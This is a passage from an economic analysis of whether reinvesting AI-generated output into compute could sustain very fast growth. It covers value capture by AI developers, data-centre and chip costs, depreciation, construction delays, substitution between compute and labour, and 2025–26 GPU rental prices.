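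How much of their gains customers save also matters. Competition usually forces businesses to pass lower costs on as lower prices, so much of the gain goes to ordinary households, which tend to save a smaller share of it than rich owners would.

### What would raise the capture rate

A developer without close rivals could charge much more, because its customers could only pay people to do the work or go without. But even a monopolist rarely captures everything. Suppose customers value a service at anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and serving them costs nothing. The most profitable single price is $50. Half of the customers buy, the service is worth $75 to them on average, and the monopolist captures two thirds of that value. It could get more by charging each customer a different price. In the worked example, a capture rate of two thirds would allow growth of 145 percent a year, until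 the monopolist started to run out of customers. At the end of 2026 the market is becoming more competitive. Forlini describes Google's new Neon model as quietly taking market share, and Amazon has just released its first open model.

A developer might also capture more of the value by selling finished work instead of access to a model. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, so the price depends on the amount of computing rather than the result. Suppose a law firm charges $500 to review a contract and an AI can do it with $5 of compute. A developer that charges twice its compute cost gets $10, or 2 percent of the value, while one that sells the review for $150 gets 30 percent.

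Rivals can sell reviews too, so the higher price lasts only while few of them can match the quality. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes expects the industry to move towards payment per completed task, but for a different reason. Companies have received enormous, unpredictable bills and want costs they can track. Customers who push for this change presumably don't expect to pay more because of it. In his own report, *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, Rolfes (2026) argues that the most expensive tokens can get work done at the lowest cost. If so, the best developer can already earn more than its rivals by charging per token, and it would gain less from switching to payment per task than in the contract example.

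The developer can also use its AI internally and keep whatever it produces. If a dollar of compute creates $3 of value a year for customers and the developer captures 30 percent, selling that compute brings in 90 cents a year. The developer therefore gains by keeping the compute for any internal use worth more than 90 cents a year. Low capture thus gives developers a reason to withhold AI labour from people who would get more value from it.

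Anthropic already plans to use much of its AI internally. Mowshowitz describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. AI research brings in no money until a better model reaches customers, so the capture rate still matters.

Developers might earn money more directly by using AI to create new products. Quinn (2026) argues in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* that higher productivity alone will not justify the investment and that AI has to open up new sources of growth. For example, a developer could use its models to design drugs and sell the drugs instead of the models. It would then need laboratories, clinical trials and a sales force, and its capture rate would depend on patents and on what health insurers agree to pay.

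## What a dollar of investment buys

In the growth rate sA − d, each dollar saved counts as a dollar of working compute. In practice, the dollar pays for buildings and grid connections as well as chips, it may produce no output for years during construction, and part of it can go to higher prices instead of more equipment.

### From savings to a working campus

Meta's Hyperion data centre, described in a March 2026 draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, is one example of the path from savings to AI labour. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, and the joint venture borrowed $27 billion from bond investors in October 2025. The money goes into a campus of about 2 gigawatts, which Meta expects to open in 2029 and will rent from then. Savings put into those bonds in 2025 will therefore produce no AI labour for about four years.

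The chips arrive later and come through a longer supply chain. A company such as Nvidia designs them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes many of them using lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Other companies supply the memory. A shortage anywhere in this chain can leave a finished building empty.

In the September version, Van Nieuwerburgh calculates the cost of a campus from its electricity supply. A campus that draws 200 megawatts delivers about 167 to its computing equipment after cooling and other losses. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws about 142 kilowatts, so the campus holds roughly 1,170 racks. At $4 million each, the racks cost about $4.7 billion, which leaves $0.9 billion of the equipment budget for items like networking and storage.

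| Part of the campus | 200 megawatts | 1 gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and cooling | $2.2 billion | $11 billion | 27% |
| Substations and grid connection | $0.4 billion | $2 billion | 5% |
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion | 68% |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion | 100% |

The racks account for only 57 cents of each dollar. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker needs $15,000 of hardware. If that figure covers only the racks, the full cost would be about $26,000. Their formula allows a cost of up to $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate, so the saving rate needed for 30 percent growth would rise from 20 to about 30 percent. The saving rate rises proportionally less than the cost because AI workers are only part of the capital that people have to buy.

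Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 later, and that they will spend $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 would cost $7.5 trillion, so most of the rest is presumably early spending on the later projects. The $10.3 trillion averages 3.63 percent of GDP a year, compared with about 2.4 percent for American railways between 1865 and 1890. The March draft put the cost at $8.2 trillion, based on announced and planned projects. Developers don't build everything they announce, and Van Nieuwerburgh warned that chip shortages could prevent the full expansion.

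According to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026), AI spending is already about 2.5 percent of American GDP, or $840 billion a year. Furman finds that the construction boom by itself has raised GDP by only 0.3 percent, because he assumes that the United States imports about 75 percent of the increase in spending. Imports let one country add compute faster than its own factories can make it, but the world as a whole can add compute only as fast as factories produce it.

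Some of the money also appears to have come from other investment rather than from people consuming less. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, a drop about half as large as the rise in AI investment. Some of that drop may have other causes, but to the extent that AI displaced other projects, compute grew without any rise in the overall saving rate.

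### How long the chips last

Large technology companies spread the cost of AI chips over about four to six years in their accounts. Michael Burry, the investor from *The Big Short*, thinks the chips' useful life is closer to two or three years. He estimated that the largest companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Rajgopal 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). The companies also disagree with each other. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers while Meta lengthened its estimate, according to the National Law Review.

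AI chips rarely break. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that an American research centre had to replace fewer than 1 percent of its AI chips a year. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of AI chip.) Google retired its last P100 chips in September after nine years. The French supercomputer Jean Zay uses its chips intensively for five or six years and then for lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

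The money a chip earns falls over time. Zeoli's main example is Nvidia's A100, which Amazon rented out for $4.10 an hour in 2020 and which now rents for between $1.02 and $1.58. Resale prices have fallen further. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running AI models on second-hand hardware, found A100s on eBay for $1,900 in March 2026, down 84 percent, and the older V100 for $60, down 99 percent. The A100's resale price fell by about 27 percent a year on average.

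In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar argues that the market for old chips is too small to justify assuming a useful life of five or six years. He cites December 2025 rents of about $2.10 an hour for the H100 and $1.35 for its predecessor, the A100. He considers both barely above running costs. But Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs only about 40 cents an hour to run, which would leave its owner about 95 cents. H100 rents on one-year contracts also rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026.

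Kshirsagar's better argument is about electricity. If a data centre can't get more power, an old chip uses power that a new one could use to do far more work, so the owner may scrap the old chip while it still runs. The shortage of new chips has probably postponed this. The evidence so far favours a chip life of six years or more, but it comes from a period when there were customers for almost any chip.

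The next table shows the cost per gigawatt under each assumption. It assumes that buildings and power equipment last 20 years, that owners replace a constant fraction of everything each year at today's prices, and that saving funds new investment worth 50 percent of the stock (sA = 0.5).

| Life of computing equipment | Replacement per year | Share of the $41 billion | Growth of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
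| 2 years | $14.7 billion | 36% | 14% |
| 3 years | $10.0 billion | 24% | 26% |
| 6 years | $5.3 billion | 13% | 37% |
| 8 years | $4.2 billion | 10% | 40% |

The third column is also the saving rate needed to keep the stock of compute constant if each dollar of compute produces $1 of output a year. If each dollar produced 50 cents, the required rate would double. Research Affiliates (2026), an investment firm, calculates that replacement would take more than four fifths of AI spending with a two-year life and more than two fifths with a seven-year life.

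Epoch AI reaches a similar result by adding up the yearly cost of a data centre with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, including the cost of capital. The total is about $8.5 billion, but it would be $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Electricity is only roughly $0.6 billion of the total, at Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Most of the cost of replacing equipment is still to come. Zeoli calculates that if the number of chips grows 50 percent a year, 61 percent of them are at most two years old. Once developers had 183 gigawatts running, replacing the equipment every six years at today's prices would cost about $850 billion a year, as much as the country now spends on the entire AI boom.

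Short lives would matter less if chips paid for themselves quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) argues that a new data centre's revenues and profits typically exceed its cost within a few quarters. Payback is slower in Zeoli's figures. An H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, earned back its cost in about 17 months because rents were then very high. At the same purchase price and the recent contract rent of $2.35 an hour, payback would take more than three years.

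### What cheaper computing changes

These replacement costs ignore the fall in the price of computing. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. If that continued, matching the $28 billion of equipment in a one-gigawatt campus would cost $3.5 billion after six years. Falling prices are also much of the reason old chips lose value. If the cost of replacing a chip's work halves every two years, the chip should lose about 29 percent of its value a year, close to the 27 percent for the A100.

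A growth model therefore has to count obsolescence consistently. Suppose owners invest 50 percent of the value of their compute each year, 10 percent of the chips drop out of use, and computing gets cheaper at a continuous rate of 35 percent a year. Measured in computing power, the stock grows 40 percent. Measured in dollars at current prices, it grows 5 percent, because the chips already installed lose value as computing gets cheaper. A model will understate growth in computing power if it subtracts obsolescence but omits the improvement in new chips, and it will overstate growth in value if it includes the improvement but omits obsolescence.

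The relevant measure depends on who owns the compute. An economy can use an old chip for as long as its work is useful, but a developer whose rivals buy new chips may have to spend just as many dollars as before to keep its customers. Rajgopal calls this maintenance spending, borrowing the idea from Warren Buffett, and notes that it can exceed the depreciation in the accounts. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the computing demand of large AI models also doubles every 6 to 10 months, several times faster than computing power per dollar.

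### Building delays

So far, every dollar has started work as soon as its owner invested it. Suppose instead that investment takes T years to come into use. The equipment that starts work today is then the result of saving T years ago, when output was smaller. If the economy grows at a continuous rate g, output back then was e^(−gT) times what it is now, so

g = sA e^(−gT) − d

Because g appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved by trial and error. The table uses depreciation of 20 percent.

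| sA | No delay | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 21% | 16% | 13% |
| 1 | 80% | 44% | 32% | 26% |
| 4 | 380% | 111% | 73% | 56% |

A delay reduces growth most when growth is fast. Raising sA from 1 to 4 adds 300 percentage points to growth if there is no delay, but only about 41 if there is a two-year delay. Even an economy with extremely productive machines would have to wait for buildings to be finished, so better machines raise growth much less than the simple formula implies.

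The relevant delay is the average time between payment and opening, weighted by cost. If a developer pays for the building and grid connection two years before opening and for the chips six months before, the average for a $41 billion campus is about one year. Hyperion's four years apply to the long-lived assets, which make up less than a third of the total cost.

A delay is far more expensive once the chips have arrived. A year without power would cost a one-gigawatt campus about $7.6 billion, more than ten times its yearly electricity bill, if its equipment lost value as fast as the A100 did. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) adds the cost of waiting to the price of electricity. In one of its cases, power effectively costs 62 cents per kilowatt-hour if an idle chip loses $1 an hour, and $1.85 if it loses $4. A gas plant for 24,000 chips supplies power at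 about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour by the paper's estimate. That is two and a half times Epoch AI's grid price, but a developer would pay it to avoid a long wait.

### When everyone buys at once

Building quickly is also more expensive than building slowly. Companies pay overtime, hire less experienced crews and make mistakes that they have to fix later. Economists call these extra expenses adjustment costs, and often assume that they grow with the speed of expansion:

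cost of investment = I × (1 + (b/2) × I/K)

I is the amount of new equipment, K is the existing stock, and b measures how sharply costs rise when equipment is added quickly. If b is 1 and the stock is 100, adding 10 units costs 10.5 and adding 100 units costs 150. If sA is also 1 and nothing delays construction, these extra costs would cut growth from 80 to 53 percent. The value of 1 for b is only an illustration, and nobody knows the right value for an economy in which AI does the building.

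Adjustment costs use up real work and materials, but when supply prices rise, a buyer who pays more for the same chip transfers the extra money to its maker. Memory is a clear recent example. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports Counterpoint Research's figures for DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion, while the quantity shipped rose only about 4 percent. If both figures cover the same twelve months, the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level, and only about 1 cent of each extra dollar went to additional memory, valued at the old prices.

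AI companies got more than 4 percent extra memory because shipments of phones and personal computers fell about 20 percent, which left more for data centres. That source of supply will run out. The head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group expects the worst of the shortage to last through mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Memory makers also have a reason to be careful about building factories, because they could end up with too many (Howell 2026, *Beyond the Memory Cycle*).

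Higher prices remove money from the loop only temporarily. Samsung made a record operating profit of roughly $80 billion in the third quarter and could spend it on new factories, which would later make memory cheaper. Until those factories open, the extra spending buys almost nothing. In a growth model, A for each new dollar therefore falls during a boom and later recovers.

Power is scarce too, though the shortage causes delays more than higher prices. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft describes access to electricity as the binding constraint in many places, because getting grid capacity and permits can take several years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants governments to clear permitting backlogs, grid queues and equipment shortages so that democracies can attract more of the investment. If equipment is scarce worldwide, faster permits in one country would partly move projects there from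 other countries.

### How fast industry could double

All these limits apply to an industry that people build. Some researchers have asked what would happen if AI could do every job, including running the robots that build factories, power plants and more robots.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) calculates the fastest rate at which the American economy could copy itself if robots and chips replaced workers. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost.) The paper applies a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to input-output tables, which record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. In this model, physical output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consume half of the output, it doubles every 20 months, which is about 50 percent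 growth a year. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result because they are such a small part of the total.

Binder assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, so the estimate is cautious in that respect. He also expects a slow start, with investors outbidding everyone else for machine tools and builders, prices of physical goods rising at first, and total production taking several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

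Davidson and Hadshar similarly think that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct the work, the number of robots could double in something like a year, as opposed to a month or a decade. The latest doubling took six years. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they expect one to five doublings before robots become cheap enough for the growth rate itself to double. The only estimate they found for robots in particular came from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't publish its raw data. They describe the analysis as a rough research note.

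Forethought applies the same reasoning to chip factories. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate. Forethought estimates an about 80 percent chance that this loop alone could sustain acceleration, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. Scarce raw materials could reduce the returns, but Forethought and Binder both doubt this. Binder notes that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect.

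These estimates agree fairly well, but each assumes that robots can already do every physical job. Current robot production offers little evidence that they can. Factories make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, and Epoch AI describes growth since the 1990s as steady but slow. This slow growth is weak evidence about a future with far more capable AI, because until now someone has had to program each arm's movements.

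Another weakness is that input-output tables describe averages. They show how much machinery an industry buys, but not whether only one company in the world can make a particular machine. In the 2026 memory market, buyers were willing to pay several times the old price, but supply had hardly grown a year later. A fully automated economy would also face such bottlenecks, at least until it had built the missing factories. They would come in the early years, when the simple models already show the slowest growth.

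Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder answers most doubts of this kind by arguing that the obstacles would only delay the explosion, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That may be right for an economy in the long run, but a developer that has borrowed to build data centres owes interest during the delay.

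## Whether output per unit of compute stays constant

The growth formula sA − d gives the same rate every year only if A, the yearly output per dollar of compute, stays the same while the stock grows. If A falls from 2 to 1.2 in the earlier example with 25 percent saving and 20 percent depreciation, growth drops from 30 to 10 percent a year. At 0.8 growth stops, because saving only pays for replacing old chips. Growth can continue while A falls, as long as A stays above d/s.

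### Average and marginal output

A is the average output of compute, or total output divided by total compute. Marginal output is what one more unit of compute would add, and it falls below the average when people put compute to its most valuable uses first. Suppose a country has enough work worth $10 an hour to occupy a million chips, enough worth $4 an hour for another million, and enough worth $2 an hour for a third million. With 3 million chips running, the average chip produces $5.33 an hour, but the last million add only $2 each. If chip owners compete, every chip rents for about $2 an hour, because an owner who charged more would lose the customers whose work is worth only $2.

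Growth of the whole economy depends on the average output of compute, $5.33, because people can save out of all of it. The decision to buy another chip depends only on the marginal output, $2. If only the owners of compute save, their stock grows at s times the marginal output, minus d. A rental price is therefore evidence about the marginal output of compute, which can be far below the average.

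### Why output per unit of compute might fall

Besides running out of valuable uses, compute can run short of something to work with. An AI that proposes ten times as many drugs still needs people to run the trials. Economists usually capture this with a formula that gives compute K and human labour L equal weight:

Y = [½K^r + ½L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. The table keeps labour at 1 and increases only compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K.

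| Compute | Output, σ = 0.5 | Per unit of compute | Output, σ = 1 | Per unit of compute | Output, σ = 2 | Per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 4.3 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.10 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.002 | 32 | 0.03 | 266 | 0.27 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 2, because even unlimited compute can't make up for the shortage of people. At an elasticity of 2, people's contribution eventually becomes negligible and output per unit of compute approaches 0.25.

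Sustained growth takes both easy substitution and cheap compute, so it isn't guaranteed even if output per unit of compute settles at a constant. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, that constant is 0.25. If one unit of output buys one unit of compute, 0.25 is far below the 0.8 that growth requires, and accumulation stops at 1.6 units of compute. If one unit of output buys ten units of compute, output per unit of spending settles at 2.5 and compute grows 42.5 percent a year indefinitely. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth stops at 24 units even at the lower price.

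Fixed inputs such as land and minerals also make output per unit of compute fall. If they earn a tenth of all income, instead of the 5 percent assumed earlier, and machines can do all the work, output is proportional to K^0.9. Ten times the compute then cuts output per unit by 21 percent. Starting from growth of 30 percent a year, with saving and depreciation as before, the slowdown looks like this:

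| Compute, relative to the start | Output per dollar of compute | Growth of compute | Years to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 30% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 20% | 9 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 12% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 5% | 54 |

Growth falls to zero when the stock reaches about 9,500 times its original size. A fixed input of this size would therefore allow decades of unusually fast growth.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, get a similar result with households that choose how much to save. In their main AGI scenario, machines can do every task after 20 years and the economy eventually grows 18 percent a year. When they add a fixed input, households stop accumulating capital once its marginal output falls to the sum of the rates of impatience and depreciation, which is 14 percent a year with their numbers. If fixed inputs earn 10 percent of income and the economy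 has one unit of them, this happens at roughly 118,000 units of capital, compared with 4.6 at the start. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise physical limits rarely say when the limits would bind. These calculations suggest that they would bind well after a takeoff has begun, if the share of income going to fixed inputs doesn't climb as they become scarce. If some mineral had no substitute, the share would climb and growth would end sooner.

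### What could raise it

Better software lets the same chips do more work, so it acts like extra compute. It raises output a lot when compute is the scarce input, but hardly at all when labor is. In the first table, software that doubles what 100 units of compute can do raises output from 30 to 57 at an elasticity of 2, but only from 1.98 to 1.99 at an elasticity of 0.5.

Software that lets compute do new tasks is much more powerful. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines or people can do some tasks, and only people can do the others. While compute is scarce, people do both kinds, and each extra machine frees a person to do something else of equal value. Output per extra machine therefore stays constant, as in an AK economy, even though machines can't do every task. Once there is enough compute to do all the tasks machines can do, people do only the remaining tasks, and each further machine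 adds less output than the last.

The next table works this out for one unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.

| Compute | Output if machines can do 90% of tasks | Added by the next unit | Output if machines can do 99% | Added by the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 90 | 53 | 0.28 | 91 | 1 |
| 900 | 92 | 0.008 | 841 | 0.86 |

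Raising the automated share of tasks from 90 to 99 percent makes no difference at 9 units of compute but multiplies output by nine at 900. To keep the marginal output of compute from falling, the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink about as fast as compute grows, so ten times the compute requires cutting that share to a tenth. If it stops shrinking at 10 percent, output can't exceed 100, which is the hundredfold limit that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated.

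AI might also design tools, robots and procedures that let other inputs keep pace. If skilled technicians' time limits a laboratory, an AI could redesign the experiments to need less of it. This is plausible because people have made similar improvements for centuries, as when farmers moved from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough, and later GPS-guided tractors. But new designs still have to be built and tested, which takes more of the physical work that is already scarce. Nobody has measured how much this would add to output per unit of compute.

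### The weak-links argument

The best-known argument for falling returns comes from the history of computers. Jones points out, in an article described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that an ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Jones argues that weak links, the tasks that computers improved least, held back total output.

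Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They find that the share of American business income paid to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If the elasticity of substitution were above one, the share should have risen as computing got cheaper. This is good evidence for low substitutability over the past 25 years, but most of it predates the AI boom. Furman estimates that AI spending has now reached about 2.5 percent of American GDP, and if that equipment earns back its cost, the share should be rising again.

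Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, based on estimates for capital and labour that mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They then ask what would happen if machines did some tasks with unlimited productivity while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. If the automated tasks account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
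|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At their preferred 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would add less than 20 percent to GDP. These figures are much smaller than Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold estimate, mostly because that estimate assumes far more automation and lets displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Letting workers move raises the gain from unlimited cognitive work to nearly 80 percent, if the displaced workers and other inputs are as productive in the remaining tasks as those already there. An office worker probably wouldn't match an experienced electrician for some years, so the actual gain is likely to be between the two figures.

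The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour also matters. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87 and think that only values below about a third would block massive gains. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is below that threshold. They argue that the published estimates are upper limits, since part of the measured substitution comes from firms automating new tasks.

Jones and Tonetti's most useful finding for the reinvestment loop may be that past growth depended on finding new uses for machines. If American firms had kept using machines only for the tasks that machines did in 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if the machines had improved as much as they did. This is because improving machines that do the same tasks quickly runs into diminishing returns. The measurement is the weak point, since Jones and Tonetti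 used ChatGPT's Deep Research to find out which tasks firms had automated each year, a method they call heroic. In their main estimate, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, assuming that firms invest 20 percent of output and AI helps produce new ideas. If machines everywhere improve at their past average rate, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is already about 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. If even a few percent of essential tasks always do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which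 Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

But the one-time gain before growth fades can be large. If machines have unlimited productivity in 95 percent of tasks, output rises about 3.6-fold under the formula above. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81 percent of tasks by 2023. If workers move from the other 19 percent of tasks into the last 5 percent, the same parameters imply output of about 8.5 times today's level.

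*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, because it expects automation to come sooner. This objection has some force. Although a model fitted to 70 years of automation can show how weak links work, it can't show how quickly AI will remove them, and the differences in the last table come mostly from that pace.

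### When compute can do all the essential work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from similar assumptions. It assumes that AGI can do any job given enough compute, though some jobs take far more than others, and that compute grows without limit. It divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand or become enormously expensive if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality or live performance, can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth elsewhere.

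A small example shows how returns behave. Suppose every unit of output requires one unit of design and one unit of repair. AI needs 1 unit of compute to do a unit of design and 100 to do a unit of repair, and the whole workforce can do one unit of either. Without compute, people split their time and produce half a unit of output. The first unit of compute takes over design, everyone moves to repair, and output doubles to 1. After that, more design is useless without more repair, so each further unit of output takes 101 units of compute:

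Y = (compute + 100)/101

The marginal output of compute starts at 0.5, falls to about 0.01 and then stays there however much compute people add. At 10,000 units, output is 100.

Restrepo proves that this pattern is general. If compute limits automation, the marginal value of compute falls continuously during the transition and settles at a positive constant. If software is the limit, that value can jump upward when a breakthrough lets AI do a new task. In both cases, output ends up growing as fast as compute. The constant returns of the AK model therefore hold even if AI is very bad at some essential jobs, as long as enough compute can make up for it.

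The proof doesn't establish how high the constant is. In the example, with 25 percent saving and 20 percent depreciation, reinvesting the output from compute could expand the stock of compute only if a unit of compute cost less than about an eightieth of a unit of output. A decline to a low constant could therefore end the reinvestment loop, just as a decline to zero would. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so his model doesn't address how that growth is financed.

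He also considers an economy that spends some of its compute on research, so that better technology makes every unit of compute more productive. If ideas get harder to find at about the rate Erdil and Besiroglu cite, output would grow roughly a third faster than compute. Growth still doesn't explode, because he assumes compute grows at a fixed rate.

The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is largely about which human tasks would remain. They list helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. In their model every task is essential, so any task that machines never learn eventually determines how fast the economy grows. In Restrepo's model, machines can do all of these tasks at some price, and any task left to people is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow without doing more of it. Kindergarten teaching might well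 be supplementary, since a growing economy could make do with the same number of classes. Wiring seems less likely to be, because every new data centre needs it.

Physical work is the most likely exception to Restrepo's premise. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, applies the observation that movement and perception are harder to automate than logic. If cognitive and physical work each have a weight of one half, only people can do the physical work, and the number of workers and their productivity stay the same, output grows half as fast as compute. If compute grew 20 percent a year, output would grow 10 percent, and output per unit of compute would fall by about a tenth each year.

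In Bara's numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. These dates are unreliable because the example appears to treat the world's AI capacity of about 10^22 operations a second as 10^22 a year, and it assumes a workforce equal to only half a million full-time workers. With capacity counted per second and a world workforce of 3.5 billion people working 2,000 hours a year, the same formula gives about 50 years for physical work. If AI computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the pace Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports, the formula gives 10 or 11 years. Both figures assume that the robots exist, and robots may arrive more slowly than the compute to run them.

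### Rents and revenue in 2025 and 2026

The rent on an H100 chip has risen as the number of chips has grown, whereas it should have fallen if compute were already running out of valuable uses. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and capacity for immediate use sold out for every type of chip. In September the Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, put the H100's rent on the trading platform Ornn at $3.28, up 22 percent in a month. It attributed the increase to companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips.

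Different sources measure rents differently, so their price levels aren't directly comparable. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October H100 transactions averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Ornn's September figures put the newer B200 at $6.75, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $9.52 in late November. That increase is too large to be only a difference in method, but the two figures can't give an exact growth rate.

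Because compute earns only a small share of income, a 1 percent increase in its quantity lowers its marginal output by roughly 1/σ percent, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and other inputs. At Epoch AI's pace, the stock of AI compute grew by about half between October 2025 and March 2026. If nothing else had changed, compute rents would have fallen 18 percent with σ at 2, and 55 percent with σ at 0.5. They instead rose 38 percent, so the amount buyers would pay for a given quantity of compute must have increased by about two thirds in the first case and about threefold in the second.

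Either increase is plausible. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an informal estimate that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, or about 2.6-fold in five months, while supply grows three- to fourfold a year. Rising rents are thus strong evidence that better models and new uses have more than offset diminishing returns so far, but they provide almost no information about how steeply returns diminish.

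Part of the increase in demand comes from software. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore do nearly 80 percent more agent work than a year earlier. An old chip that can do more work is worth more to its owner, even when each piece of work sells for less.

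Also, not all buyers are paying for compute out of current earnings. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI's annualised revenue was a little over $20 billion, or roughly $1.35 per chip-hour, which is less than the $1.70 it cost to rent an H100 for an hour that autumn. OpenAI used many of those chips to train models and serve people who don't pay. Still, when investors cover the difference, rents reflect what investors expect compute to earn later as well as what it produces now.

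OpenAI's revenue has held steady at $10 billion per gigawatt, but its revenue per operation has fallen because a gigawatt of newer chips does more computing. For reinvestment, revenue per dollar spent on compute matters more than revenue per operation, because the same savings buy more operations as computing gets cheaper.

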